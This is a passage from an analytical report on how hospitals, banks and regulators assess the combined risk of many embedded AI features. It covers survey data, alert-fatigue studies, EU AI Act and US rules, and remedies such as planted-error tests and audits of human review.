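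The survey asked hospitals with predictive AI whether they had evaluated their models for accuracy and bias, and whether they evaluated or monitored them after launch.

| Evaluation in 2024 | At least some models | All or most models | Some or few models | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| After launch | 79% | 58% | 20% | 18% |

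Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals that tested all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% to 71%, and the share that tested them for bias rose from 44% to 57%. Still, 42% of hospitals did not report checking most of their models after launch.

Nearly one in five respondents to ONC's survey didn't know whether anyone checked the models after launch, even though the survey was meant for whoever knew most about the hospital's health IT, typically the chief information officer. Someone else may have been checking. In 74% of hospitals, more than one body was accountable for evaluating predictive AI, most often a dedicated committee or the heads of departments. ONC likens this to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check the same models. But each body may know only about its own tools.

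A hospital could truthfully answer "all models" to every question without counting how many outputs one nurse receives or tracing an error from one model to another. The survey therefore shows that hospitals commonly assess individual models, but it doesn't show how many also measure the combined effect.

Where a model comes from affects what a hospital can find out about it. Among hospitals with predictive AI, 80% had models from their EHR vendor, 52% had models from another company, and 50% had built their own. These shares add up to 182%, so at least 41% of the hospitals had models from more than one kind of source. A hospital that builds a model can examine its code and training data if the model starts to fail. With a vendor's model, the hospital can compare the predictions with what happened to its patients, but it depends on the vendor to explain why any were wrong.

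Hospitals also use vendors' models for more sensitive work. Among hospitals with models from their EHR vendor, 53% used predictive AI to recommend treatments, compared with 16% of those that relied only on other sources. But hospitals that used the leading EHR vendor were more likely than others to test models locally. Large hospitals and members of hospital systems also tested more, so the vendor may not be the reason.

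### What a trial of one alert can miss

Randomised trials, the most rigorous way to assess a feature, usually assess it alone. *Design and implementation of Electronic Health Record Computerised Decision Support System (CDSS)* (Chen, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 106 randomised trials of decision support built into health records. Only six mentioned whether the site had other decision support tools. About 15% of the trials of alerts measured alert fatigue, and three of the 106 reported monitoring the tool's performance during use.

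Some research teams may have known about the other alerts and left them out of their papers. The review's search ended in April 2022, before hospitals began to adopt generative AI widely, and the review excluded tools for billing, medical imaging and documentation. It therefore provides evidence about how researchers have tested alerts and recommendations, but not about how they test AI drafts.

A trial of a new alert compares care with and without it while every other alert stays on in both groups, so it measures the effect of adding that alert to the existing ones. The result may not hold at a hospital with three times as many alerts, and readers can't judge whether it should if the paper doesn't report how many were already in use. A trial that measures only whether clinicians better treat the condition the alert targets will also miss any drop in their response to other alerts.

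Suppose that a single alert improves care for its target by six percentage points, the average improvement in a 2020 meta-analysis that Chen and colleagues cite. Suppose also that each additional alert reduces every alert's improvement by half a point, because clinicians have less attention for each one. The half point is not a measured figure. If the targets are equally important, the improvements can be added.

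| Alerts in use | Improvement that a trial of the newest alert finds | Total improvement from all alerts | Change in the total from adding the newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6 | +6 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 18 | +3 |
| 7 | 3.0 | 21 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 15 | −3 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 6 | −5 |

The total peaks at 21 points with six or seven alerts. Each alert from the eighth to the twelfth still improves care for its own target, so a large enough trial would show that it works. But each one also makes care worse overall, and a hospital with all twelve does no better than a hospital with one.

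With a smaller loss of a tenth of a point per alert, the total would keep rising until the hospital had about 30 alerts. With no loss, the hospital could get the right total by adding up the results of single trials. The UCLA study of the depression alert suggests there is some loss, but it can't show how much.

Researchers could measure the loss in trials they already run, because hospital software logs responses to every alert, but they would need to randomise clinicians or whole clinics instead of patients. If the same doctor sees the new alert for some patients and not others, any fatigue will affect both groups and the comparison won't show it. Chen and colleagues found that 55 of the 106 trials had randomised whole groups, so about half already had a suitable design.

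### Risk categories and the EU's exemptions

Regulators usually sort AI systems into risk categories, which can also hide the total because category labels, unlike numerical estimates of harm, can't be added up. Suppose a hospital labels a feature "low risk" if it expects less than one serious harm from it a year. Every feature in the earlier volume example would qualify, with an expected 0.37 serious harms each, although the 100 features together would cause an expected 37 a year.

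The European Union's AI Act relies on such categories. Its main duties apply to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. One is AI in products that already need outside safety checks, such as many medical devices. The other is AI for specific uses listed in the Act's Annex III, across eight areas including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services.

A system with a use on the Annex III list can still escape the high-risk category. Under Article 6(3), as set out on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, it is exempt if it meets one of four conditions:

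- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade the pupil is applying for.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, such as by pointing out contradictions in a finished decision.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, such as a teacher's inconsistent grading. It must not replace or influence the original assessment without proper human review.
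- It performs a preparatory task, such as finding the legal provisions that apply to a claim for benefits.

No system that profiles people is exempt. Profiling means automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their health or performance at work.

The four conditions concern what a system does, regardless of how often it does it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a system needs to meet only one condition, with no separate assessment of any remaining risk. A sorting tool that handles a hundred applications a year therefore falls into the same category as one that handles ten million. The company that supplies the system, which the Act calls the provider, assesses for itself whether the system meets a condition and must document that assessment. Authorities can check the result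 and impose penalties for misclassification.

However, the draft treats several AI systems as one if their "combined intended purpose or joint outputs materially influence an individual decision" in a listed use. A component that would have been exempt on its own then loses its exemption. The rule is meant to stop companies from dividing a high-risk system into harmless-looking parts, and it also covers AI agents that work together. It doesn't apply to procedural or preparatory functions that are "genuinely separable" and don't shape the outputs that influence the decision.

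Providers also can't make a system exempt just by requiring a person to approve its output. Otherwise, vendors could describe almost any embedded feature as help for a human who makes the final decision.

The joint-output test covers chaining well, since an early feature that feeds a later one helps shape the same decision. It covers other ways that risk accumulates much less well. Twelve features that influence twelve different decisions count as twelve separate systems under the test, even if one tired employee checks them all. The test doesn't apply to features outside the listed uses, such as an office email summary.

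It is also unclear who would apply the test when a hospital connects features from several companies. Each provider classifies its own product before sale, based on the use it intends. An organisation can take on a provider's duties if it changes a product's purpose in a way that makes the product high-risk, but connecting two products may not count as such a change. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how responsibility passes between companies.

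The guidelines could still change. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July, according to its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page, which still describes the text as a draft. The compliance vendor Secure Privacy expects the final version by the end of 2026 (*EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*). Even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

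The duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the Annex III uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amendment adopted in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains in an October 2026 update. The delay was partly because European standards bodies had missed their deadlines for the technical standards that companies need.

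### Aggregate risk in American banks

American bank regulators address the total most directly. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on the models banks use to estimate values and predict events. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls it sound practice to assess model risk "both individually and in aggregate".

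The guidance attributes aggregate risk to models that interact or depend on one another, to shared assumptions, data or methods, and to anything else that could harm several models' outputs at the same time. This definition covers chaining and shared causes almost explicitly. An overworked analyst who reviews the output of five models could arguably fall under its last part, although the guidance doesn't mention reviewers' attention.

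Suppose a bank has one model that estimates customers' incomes from their account activity and another that uses the same activity to detect fraud. Separate tests might have found each model accurate last year, but a change in how the bank labels transactions could make both wrong on the same day. If the bank records which data each model uses, it would at least know to retest both.

Banks can still treat minor models lightly. Under the guidance, a model's importance depends on its purpose and on how much business relies on it. If a bank considers a model immaterial, it may only need to list the model, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it more important. Keeping minor models on the list makes the total easier to estimate than exempting them outright would.

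The guidance also applies to models that banks buy from vendors, even though vendors may withhold the code, data or method. A bank should still learn how the product works and check its results against real outcomes.

But the guidance excludes software that only follows fixed rules, as well as generative and agentic AI, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers the fraud score that an analyst sees beside a customer's name, but not an AI-written summary of the customer's complaints. The agencies expect each bank to decide how to govern the excluded tools. Many of the embedded features that have spread since 2023 write or summarise text, so the clearest official statement about aggregate risk doesn't apply to them.

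The statement is also weak where it does apply. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it. Regulators can still act if poor model management leads to illegal or unsafe practices. The guidance shows that regulators consider aggregate assessment feasible for large banks, but it does not show that banks do it well.

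### American rules for health software

In American health care, two federal bodies have had rules for decision support software, and both have looked mainly at individual tools. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that counts as a medical device. Software for clinicians avoids this review if it meets four criteria, as summarised by the National Law Review: it must not analyse medical images or signals from devices, it must use ordinary medical information such as diagnoses and test results, it must offer suggestions rather than commands, and it must explain its recommendations well enough for clinicians to review their basis independently.

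The FDA issued new guidance on these criteria on 6 January 2026, replacing a 2022 version that critics said went beyond the law. The agency presented the change as part of an effort to cut regulation, but Danzis and Dworkin (2026), in *What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software*, consider the revisions more measured than some had expected.

The fourth criterion matters most for oversight. As quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), it requires that the software not be intended for clinicians to "rely primarily on any of such recommendations" when they diagnose or treat a patient. The criterion covers the software's intended use and what it lets clinicians do, not what they actually do.

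People may be able to review each AI feature's output but not the output of all the features together. If 12 features each make a recommendation that takes a minute to check, checking them all would take 12 minutes of a 15-minute appointment, so the doctor would have to ignore most of the recommendations or rely on them without checking.

The other set of rules came from ONC. Since January 2025, certified record software with a predictive tool has had to give users access to 31 facts about the tool, often called a model card. These include who built and paid for the tool, what data it learned from, how well it performs and how its developer will monitor it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on a health-care blog. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

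ONC is now removing both requirements. Its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026 and takes effect 60 days later. Nonalgorithmic gives the date as 28 December, so the old requirements still apply for most of that month. The final rule is otherwise narrower than the proposal. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC had planned to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. The final rule removed 14.

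ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during patient care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the government expects the rule to save $1.55 billion. That figure covers all the rule's changes, so it doesn't show what the cards cost.

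Nonalgorithmic reports that most public comments on the cards opposed removing them, and that some pointed out that the main readers had always been the hospital staff who buy and govern software, not clinicians. In *ASTP/ONC HTI-5 Proposed Rule* (2026), the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) supported the rule's general aims but warned that less transparency about AI could bring unintended risks.

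The objection about readers is a good one. A doctor with a patient in the room has little use for a description of training data, but a purchasing committee may have no other source for that information. The cards may therefore still have been useful, even though few clinicians opened them. A more relevant measure would be how often committees used the cards to reject or question a product.

Each model card described one tool, but a hospital could have compared cards to look for shared weaknesses. For example, it could have checked whether its sepsis alert and its readmission score were trained on data from the same patients. Hospitals can still demand this information in their contracts. A large hospital system may well get it, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power with vendors, and ONC's survey suggests that small hospitals already do less testing.

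Many decision support tools also fall outside the FDA's review. Nonalgorithmic points out that once the cards are gone, the only federal requirement left for those tools will be the rule against discrimination. A tool that performs equally badly for every group of patients could satisfy that rule.

### Twelve features that only prepare a decision

Consider a record system that helps an official decide whether a patient leaving hospital should receive publicly funded care at home. It has twelve AI features, and none of them recommends an answer:

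- Four handle documents by converting scanned letters to text, filing them, marking duplicates and flagging missing forms.
- Two translate foreign letters and transcribe the interview with the patient.
- Four select information by listing medicines, summarising the medical history, summarising the interview and highlighting what has changed since the last assessment.
- One finds the eligibility rules that apply.
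- One drafts the background section of the decision letter.

In the EU, eligibility for essential public services is on the Annex III list. Assessed one at a time, the document features would probably be exempt, because they closely resemble the draft guidelines' examples of narrow procedural tasks. The search for eligibility rules also resembles one of the draft's examples of preparatory work. The summaries are harder to classify, because a summary has to leave things out, and under the draft, a system that sorts material into "useful" and "less useful" is doing more than a procedural task. A summary that assessed how well the patient copes alone might count as profiling.

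The joint-output test would probably make most of the system high-risk. The official reads the summaries, the list of changes and the drafted background as one account of the patient, and that account is likely to influence the decision. The translations and transcripts feed into that account, so they would lose their exemptions too. The feature that flags missing forms might remain exempt because it is separable. Once the system counted as high-risk, the Act's human oversight requirements would apply to it as a whole.

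Suppose the same features prepared a decision about which drug to prescribe. That decision is not on the Annex III list, so the joint-output test wouldn't apply, although some of the features might count as medical devices. The doctor would find twelve outputs as hard to check as the official does, but the rule for combined systems protects only the person applying for home care.

An American bank might have a similar system for loan applications, with three statistical models and nine features that write, translate or summarise text. Under the guidance, the bank would examine how the three models depend on one another, but the nine text features would be out of scope. If a summary misquoted a model's income estimate, the loan officer would see a wrong figure even though the model had worked correctly. The bank would catch this only if its own policy covered the connection between the model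 and the summary feature.

In an American hospital, the FDA's criteria would apply to the information each feature gave a clinician. Filing and translation involve no clinical recommendation. The summaries would probably avoid device review if they used ordinary records and linked each statement to its source so a clinician could check it. The four criteria don't require anyone to add up how long those checks would take. From 28 December, the vendor will also no longer have to supply a model card for any feature that counts as a predictive tool.

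The three systems therefore differ on whether features count singly or together. The EU's draft combines features that influence the same listed decision. The American bank guidance combines models that share data or depend on one another, but leaves out most text-writing features. The FDA's criteria don't combine features. None of the three limits how many outputs one person can be asked to review, or requires an institution to measure that number.

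This supports the fifth premise as it applies to regulation, with an important exception for listed uses in the EU if the final guidelines keep the joint-output test. The support is weaker for hospital practice because most hospitals with predictive AI have a committee that could examine the total, though the survey doesn't show how many of them do so.

### The case for assessing features singly

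Regulators have good reasons to assess features one at a time. The number of combinations grows far faster than the number of features. Twelve features form 66 pairs and 4,083 groups of two or more, and a hospital with 100 features has 4,950 pairs. Vendors may change some of those features every quarter. Nobody could test every combination, and requiring it would stop hospitals from using even valuable tools.

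Testing one feature can also find problems that a total, such as the number of AI outputs each reviewer handled, would hide. Nonalgorithmic describes records from a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, but the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians had therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI did not.

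Sorting features by risk also makes better use of limited time. Suppose a hospital committee has 1,000 hours a year to review 100 features. If it divides the time equally, each feature gets 10 hours. If it gives 100 hours to each of the five most dangerous, the other 95 still get more than five hours each. The European Commission similarly defends its limited list of high-risk uses as a way to concentrate on serious uses and spare most AI systems unnecessary burdens.

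These are strong arguments against testing every combination, but measuring the total doesn't require that. A hospital can count how many outputs a nurse receives in a shift, or plant known errors to see how many go undetected, without knowing which features interact. In the example with twelve alerts, tracking how clinicians responded to the older alerts would be enough to discover that the newest ones were doing harm, without testing all 66 pairs.

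Responsibility is the most difficult issue. A vendor can fairly answer for the accuracy of its own chart summary, since it controls the design and can fix errors. But it can't know which other companies' features the hospital has switched on, or how much time staff have to read their output. If a regulator held every vendor responsible for the combined effect of all the features, each could blame the others, and injured patients might find it harder to hold anyone to account.

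Only the hospital can see everything that appears on its own screens, so it is the natural one to assess the total. But it doesn't control the features' design, and it may not be able to tell whether two of them share a model. It needs vendors to disclose what their features are built on, but ONC's new rule will make that disclosure voluntary for predictive tools in certified records.

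## Which remedies restore scrutiny

A hospital that takes responsibility for the total number of AI outputs its staff review can show them fewer outputs, help them find the important ones, measure how many errors they catch, or stop asking them to review some outputs. These remedies address different problems, so each needs its own kind of evidence. Deleting alerts, for example, improves scrutiny only if staff then respond better to the rest.

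| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Removing outputs and repeats | Too little time for each output, or weariness from seeing it again | Staff respond better to outputs the hospital left unchanged |
| Sorting by severity or job | Difficulty telling which outputs matter | Staff act correctly on more of the important outputs |
| Planted errors and audits | Nobody knows how many errors staff miss | The hospital finds weak checking and can correct it |
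| Breaks and rotation | Fatigue and loss of skill | Staff catch more errors late in a shift, or without AI |
| Extra steps before approval | Approval out of habit | Staff approve fewer wrong outputs |
| Inventory and central reporting | Nobody adds up the harms | The hospital finds problems that reviews of single features missed |
| Automatic checks and sampling | Individual review that catches little | Fewer errors get through for the same staff time |

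### Removing alerts

A hospital group in Singapore cut its interruptive alerts by 60%. *Optimizing Best Practice Advisory alerts in electronic medical records* (Ng, Kansal and colleagues, 2023) describes how the group revised seven alerts in 2019 and 2020. Four of them reminded staff to review a patient's allergies. These had appeared to nurses, who weren't allowed to verify allergies, and to doctors who were ordering blood tests or only looking at the order screen. The group stopped showing them to nurses and limited them to orders for medicines. It also removed two other alerts, including one about urinary catheters left in for more than three days.

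| Monthly median | 2018 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptive alerts | 297,178 | 120,093 |
| Share on which staff took action | 8.0% | 54.7% |
| Share on which doctors took action | 9.1% | 63.1% |
| Share on which nurses took action | 6.0% | 27.0% |

Some of the improvement is automatic, because when a hospital removes alerts that nobody could act on, the share acted on rises even if nobody reads more carefully. Staff in Singapore acted on roughly 23,800 alerts a month in 2018, and the same number would have been 20% of the alerts in 2021. The actual share in 2021 was 54.7%, so they must have acted on nearly three times as many alerts as in 2018.

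Staff may have been paying more attention, but the hospital had also introduced over 300 new types of alert, which may have been easier to act on. The 2018 figures are also inconsistent. Ng and colleagues report that staff acted on 32.6% of the seven revised alerts that year. That would be about 78,700 actions a month, over three times the total number of actions for all alerts. If the 32.6% is right, the overall rate in 2018 was at least 26% instead of 8%, and the improvement was much smaller.

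Ng and colleagues counted any response other than cancelling, dismissing or merely acknowledging an alert as an action. They did not check patients' charts to see whether the action was appropriate or whether staff completed it. They found no serious safety events linked to the changes. Catheter infections rose in both places that tracked them, from 3.39 to 4.26 per 1,000 catheter days in intensive care and from 2.68 to 3.57 in the community hospital. Chance could easily explain both increases, but the study couldn't rule out some harm from removing the catheter alert.

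A children's hospital provides a better test of whether fewer alerts leave more attention for the rest. *Optimization of drug-drug interaction alert rules* (Simpao, Ahumada and colleagues, 2015) reports that the hospital switched off irrelevant drug interaction alerts in three rounds. Pharmacists then received 25.1 medication alerts per 100 orders, down from 58.7. They also overrode 85.7% of the interaction alerts that the hospital had left unchanged, down from 93.1%, which means they heeded about 14 in every 100 of these alerts instead of seven.

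Because the hospital had not changed these alerts, better wording or rules can't explain the increase. But the study had no comparison hospital, and its abstract doesn't report whether the additional responses were right. Pharmacists still overrode six in seven of the unchanged alerts after their alert load more than halved, so the number of alerts was probably not the main reason for most overrides.

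At a Japanese university hospital, 81% of the physicians who answered a survey said they received too many alerts, and 55% sometimes dismissed them unread. The hospital then removed two types of alert that had appeared about 13,000 times a month (Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025, *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*). One only informed doctors that a drug was powerful. The other warned that the hospital would receive less money for a prescription with seven or more drugs, and doctors had ranked it the second most annoying of 35 types.

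After the hospital removed the alert, the share of prescriptions with seven or more drugs rose by about half a percentage point. The increase was small but statistically significant, although the paper's abstract says prescribing did not change significantly. Doctors may therefore have been heeding an alert they disliked. Takizawa and colleagues did not measure whether doctors responded better to the remaining alerts, so the programme shows only that the number of alerts fell.

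Hospitals also have reason to be careful about which alerts they remove. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that 58 reported better prescribing with alerts. The proportion was lower among randomised trials (8 of 13), and most of the studies had weaknesses in their methods. All four studies of drug allergy alerts found an improvement, even though clinicians in many hospitals override most of these alerts. A high override rate is therefore a reason to examine an alert but does not by itself justify deleting it.

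### Repeats and limits per user

Suppressing repeat alerts is less risky than removing an alert, because the clinician still sees it once. It may also reduce both overload and desensitization. Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians in New York clinics who received more repeats accepted fewer reminders, although patients' circumstances could explain part of that link.

*Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* found that postponing an alert about smoking saved clinicians no time compared with completing it, partly because postponed alerts came back. It suggests showing the alert at most two or three times per visit, though it did not test that limit. Clinicians responded far more often when the alert interrupted them, so the study did not recommend making it passive.

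A hospital could also limit the total number of outputs each person receives. In the time-budget model, halving a load of 300 outputs a day would cut undetected errors by about 70%. But nobody knows the right limit for a real ward. Ng and colleagues found no data on the best number of alerts, and *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* calls the optimal volume unknown. A strict limit could also block a valid warning because it came after the limit was reached. It would be safer to apply the limit when the hospital approves features, so that a department at its limit has to retire or reduce one feature before adding another.

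All of these results concern alerts. A hospital loses little by removing an alert that everyone rightly ignores, but if it removes a useful AI draft, somebody has to write the text, so the best drafts to remove are those nobody needs. In the New York health system whose staff used few of their AI-drafted replies, the software also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that received no reply. A filter that predicted which messages needed an answer could have removed most of the drafts without adding to anyone's work.

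### Sorting by severity and by job

Tiering means varying how alerts look or what they require according to their severity. For example, an alert about a dangerous drug interaction might stop the doctor with a red box, while one about a minor interaction appears as a line of text. Role routing means sending an alert to the person best placed to judge it, such as a pharmacist instead of the prescribing doctor.

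*Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) reviewed 39 articles from 2007 to 2017 and compared the 22 studies that checked whether prescriptions actually changed. Prescribers changed the prescription after 38.7% of pop-up alerts that interrupted them, compared with 61.6% of alerts under other arrangements. Routing alerts by role appeared to raise acceptance, but tiering alerts, offering shortcuts for common corrections and requiring a reason for overriding did not.

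The comparison is weak evidence of causation. Only seven studies used an alternative to pop-ups, four of those sent alerts to pharmacists, and the hospitals differed in many other ways. The result for tiering is especially uncertain because Hussain and colleagues compared different hospitals. They cite earlier work in which tiered alerts seemed to do well, and a hospital that sorted its own alerts by severity might still see an improvement.

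Role routing's advantage also comes partly from what the acceptance rate counts. *Detection of Drug-Related Problems through a Clinical Decision Support System* describes a system that sent alerts to a clinical pharmacy team, which decided whether to recommend a change to the physician.

| | Critical alerts | Noncritical alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Technically valid alerts | 1,554 | 2,058 |
| Recommendations from pharmacists | 594 | 476 |
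| Recommendations that physicians accepted | 423 (71.2%) | 276 (58.0%) |
| Accepted, as a share of valid alerts | 27.2% | 13.4% |

Physicians accepted most of the recommendations they saw because pharmacists had already filtered out 70% of the valid alerts. Only about a fifth of the valid alerts led to an accepted recommendation, which would be a low rate for pop-up alerts. But the filtering still helped, since physicians had to consider 1,070 recommendations instead of 3,612 alerts, and each came from a colleague who had judged it worth raising.

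In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, ward pharmacists still had to read all 1,799 alerts, but judged only 105 (5.8%) both appropriate and relevant to the patient. The alerts led to 86 interventions, while the pharmacists' own review of patients' medicines led to another 158. Routing alerts to pharmacists could make care worse if it left them too little time for that review. The pharmacists at the children's hospital had overridden 93% of some alerts, which also shows that specialists can receive too many.

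Routing would suit some AI outputs well. A pharmacist could check pre-filled orders for high-risk drugs, and a coder could check billing suggestions. Routing would work poorly for conversation summaries, because only the people who were there can notice what a summary left out.

### How a planted-error test works

A hospital can measure how many errors staff catch by planting some in the AI's output, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands in its coding agent. Mitchell and colleagues call these planted items canaries. Airport security agencies similarly project images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags.

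The hospital first writes realistic examples of errors that matter, such as a missing allergy or a weekly drug listed as daily. It inserts them into randomly selected ordinary outputs and records whether the user corrects each one. If the user approves a planted error, the software has to block it before it reaches a patient or a record, then show the user what happened.

Suppose staff catch 30 of 50 planted errors. The estimated detection rate is 60%, and the usual formula, 0.6 ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), gives a 95% interval of roughly 46% to 74%. The hospital can be fairly sure that staff miss at least a quarter of such errors, but it doesn't know whether they miss more than half.

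The hospital can also use the rate to estimate how many real errors went undetected. If staff reported 12 real errors in the same outputs and detect 60% of errors, there were probably about 20 in all, so they missed about eight. Across the interval for the detection rate, the number missed could be anywhere from four to 14. The estimate assumes that staff report every error they catch and that the planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. If the planted errors are more obvious, the hospital will underestimate how many real ones staff miss.

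Fifty planted errors are too few to reveal a moderate decline in the share that staff catch. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50%, a hospital would need about 385 planted errors in each period. Testing one person is even less informative, because a nurse who catches three of five errors could have a true rate anywhere from 15% to 95%. The method is therefore suited to comparing large teams or types of output, but not to judging individuals.

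Each planted error also takes up some of the attention that the test measures. If one takes a minute to find, correct and discuss, two rounds of 385 would take about 13 hours of staff time. Planting too many would also distort the result, because people catch a larger share of what they are looking for when it is more common. If 1% of outputs contain real errors and the hospital plants errors in another 1%, errors become twice as common. The test might then make checking look better than it is on a normal day, although the extra vigilance would be useful.

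Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that a measure can become misleading once people have a reason to score well on it. A nurse whose appraisal depended on catching planted errors might learn to recognise their style and neglect other mistakes. Reporting results by team, not by individual, would reduce both problems.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers who miss a planted error could be given a break, a different task or retraining, but they report no trial showing that people check better afterwards. Anthropic's test is good evidence that planted errors can expose poor review, but it wasn't designed to measure whether they improve review.

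### Audits, rotation and friction

In a random audit, a second person takes a sample of approved outputs and compares each with its source. Unlike a planted error, an audit takes up none of the original reviewer's attention, and it finds the real mistakes that got through, including omissions. But audits need large samples when errors are rare. If 1% of summaries contain an error and staff catch 60% of those, about 0.4% of approved summaries are wrong. An audit of 300 would find about one error on average, and would find none 30% of the time.

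A hospital could plant errors to estimate how well staff check AI outputs, and audit records to see what kinds of mistake reach them. It could also audit more of the outputs where a mistake would do the most harm, since a random sample will consist mostly of trivial outputs.

Breaks and rotation are meant for people who are tired or out of practice. Mitchell and colleagues suggest enforced breaks, moving people between tasks, and alternating between work with and without AI. Rest seemed to restore emergency doctors' willingness to open an AI tool, but that is not evidence of better checking. Rotation may also do little for a nurse whose new ward has the same AI features.

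Alternating between work with and without AI is a plausible way to keep skills, but it may not be enough, since the Polish doctors who found fewer adenomas in unaided colonoscopies had been doing this. A hospital that adopts this practice should therefore test unaided performance before introducing the AI and again several months later.

Friction means making users take an extra step before they approve an output. The step could interrupt a habit, but people can also develop a habit of completing it. For instance, many hospitals require a reason for overriding an alert, but Hussain and colleagues cite a study that found evidence of monitoring in only 36% of the cases where doctors had said they would monitor the patient.

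Stronger friction can have side effects. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* describes a randomised trial of an alert that made it very hard to prescribe a common antibiotic with the blood thinner warfarin. The alert improved prescribing, but the researchers ended the trial early because some patients got a needed antibiotic late and others had their warfarin stopped by mistake. The review reports no lasting harm, but the case still shows why hospitals should reserve such obstacles for errors that are both serious and clear-cut.

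Another form of friction is to have users record their own answer before they see the AI's, which addresses the tendency to defer to a suggestion that arrives first. This is practical for a short decision, such as a dose or a diagnosis, because writing "15 mg weekly" takes a few seconds. It would defeat the purpose of an AI-drafted message, because the clinician would have to write the message before seeing the draft.

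### Seeing every feature together

A hospital that adopts any of these remedies still has to find out which AI features it has and decide where to start. The Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of American health-care organisations, includes a sample policy for this in its *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026). Under the policy, the hospital lists the embedded features it could activate later as well as those in use, and keeps embedded AI off until a committee has reviewed it.

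The guide also explains how to look for AI that is already running, for example by monitoring network traffic for connections to known AI services or comparing medical devices with the FDA's list of AI-enabled ones. These methods may miss a feature that runs on the record vendor's servers, because its traffic would look like ordinary use of the record. The policy also works only if the hospital can switch features off, and it may not be able to when a vendor sends the same update to every customer.

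Central reporting lets a hospital compare problems across features. Joyce and colleagues describe how Duke Health added an AI flag to the form that staff already use to report safety events. When a report has the flag, a clinical reviewer, a central monitor from the AI governance team, and the people responsible for that tool join the investigation. A separate database collects lesser concerns, such as a feature that disrupts work. Dashboards show how often problems occur, how severe they are, and which tools and locations they involve.

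If three features began omitting allergies in the same week, a system like this could reveal a shared cause that three separate investigations might miss. Some faults may be visible only across hospitals, because each hospital has just one or two cases. Joyce and colleagues point to an American College of Radiology registry that pools results from certain AI tools at many organisations and reports patterns back to them.

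The paper explains how Duke's system works but gives no figures on the problems it has found or the harm it has prevented. The system also depends on someone noticing errors. Ten reported errors would suggest about 17 real ones if staff catch 60%, but about 33 if they catch 30%, so a fall in reports could mean that there are fewer errors or that staff are catching a smaller share of them. A hospital would need the results of planted-error tests on the same dashboard to know which.

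An inventory would also need to count outputs per user. In Singapore, the number of alert types rose from 54 to 360, while the average doctor's monthly alerts fell from about 280 to about 118. Someone counting only alert types would have concluded that the burden was getting much worse. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* recommends measuring how many alerts staff receive, how many they can act on, and how the load falls on different jobs, instead of relying on a single override rate.

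Somebody then has to act on the count. At Duke, each tool has its own clinical and technical owners, who could truthfully say that it adds only a few outputs a day. A hospital could also appoint one owner for the total, with the authority to delay, limit or switch off a feature that works well on its own. Without that authority, the owner could report that nurses were overloaded but would have to persuade dozens of other people to act.

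### Whether to drop individual review

A more radical proposal is to replace human review of each output with automatic checks and random samples where reviewers catch few errors. Anthropic made this kind of change when it replaced manual approval with an automated check as the default in its coding agent. Joyce and colleagues also accept that some outputs may not need human review, if strict risk thresholds trigger it when needed.

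Suppose a hospital produces 10,000 AI summaries a month and 1% contain an error. Staff spend 10 seconds checking each one and catch 10% of the errors, so they spend about 28 hours finding 10 errors. Now suppose software compares each summary with the chart and flags half of the wrong summaries, along with 2% of the correct ones. Staff would receive 248 flags. If they spent two minutes on each and recognised 80% of the errors among them, they would find 40 errors in about eight hours. The hospital could spend another 17 hours auditing 200 summaries and still use less time than before.

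These figures are assumptions, and the result depends most on how many errors the software finds. If it found only 10% of them, staff would catch eight, two fewer than by reading everything. In the original example, only about a fifth of the flags would be correct, so staff might also start to ignore them. The hospital should run the new checks alongside individual review for a while, with the same planted errors, before it drops anything.

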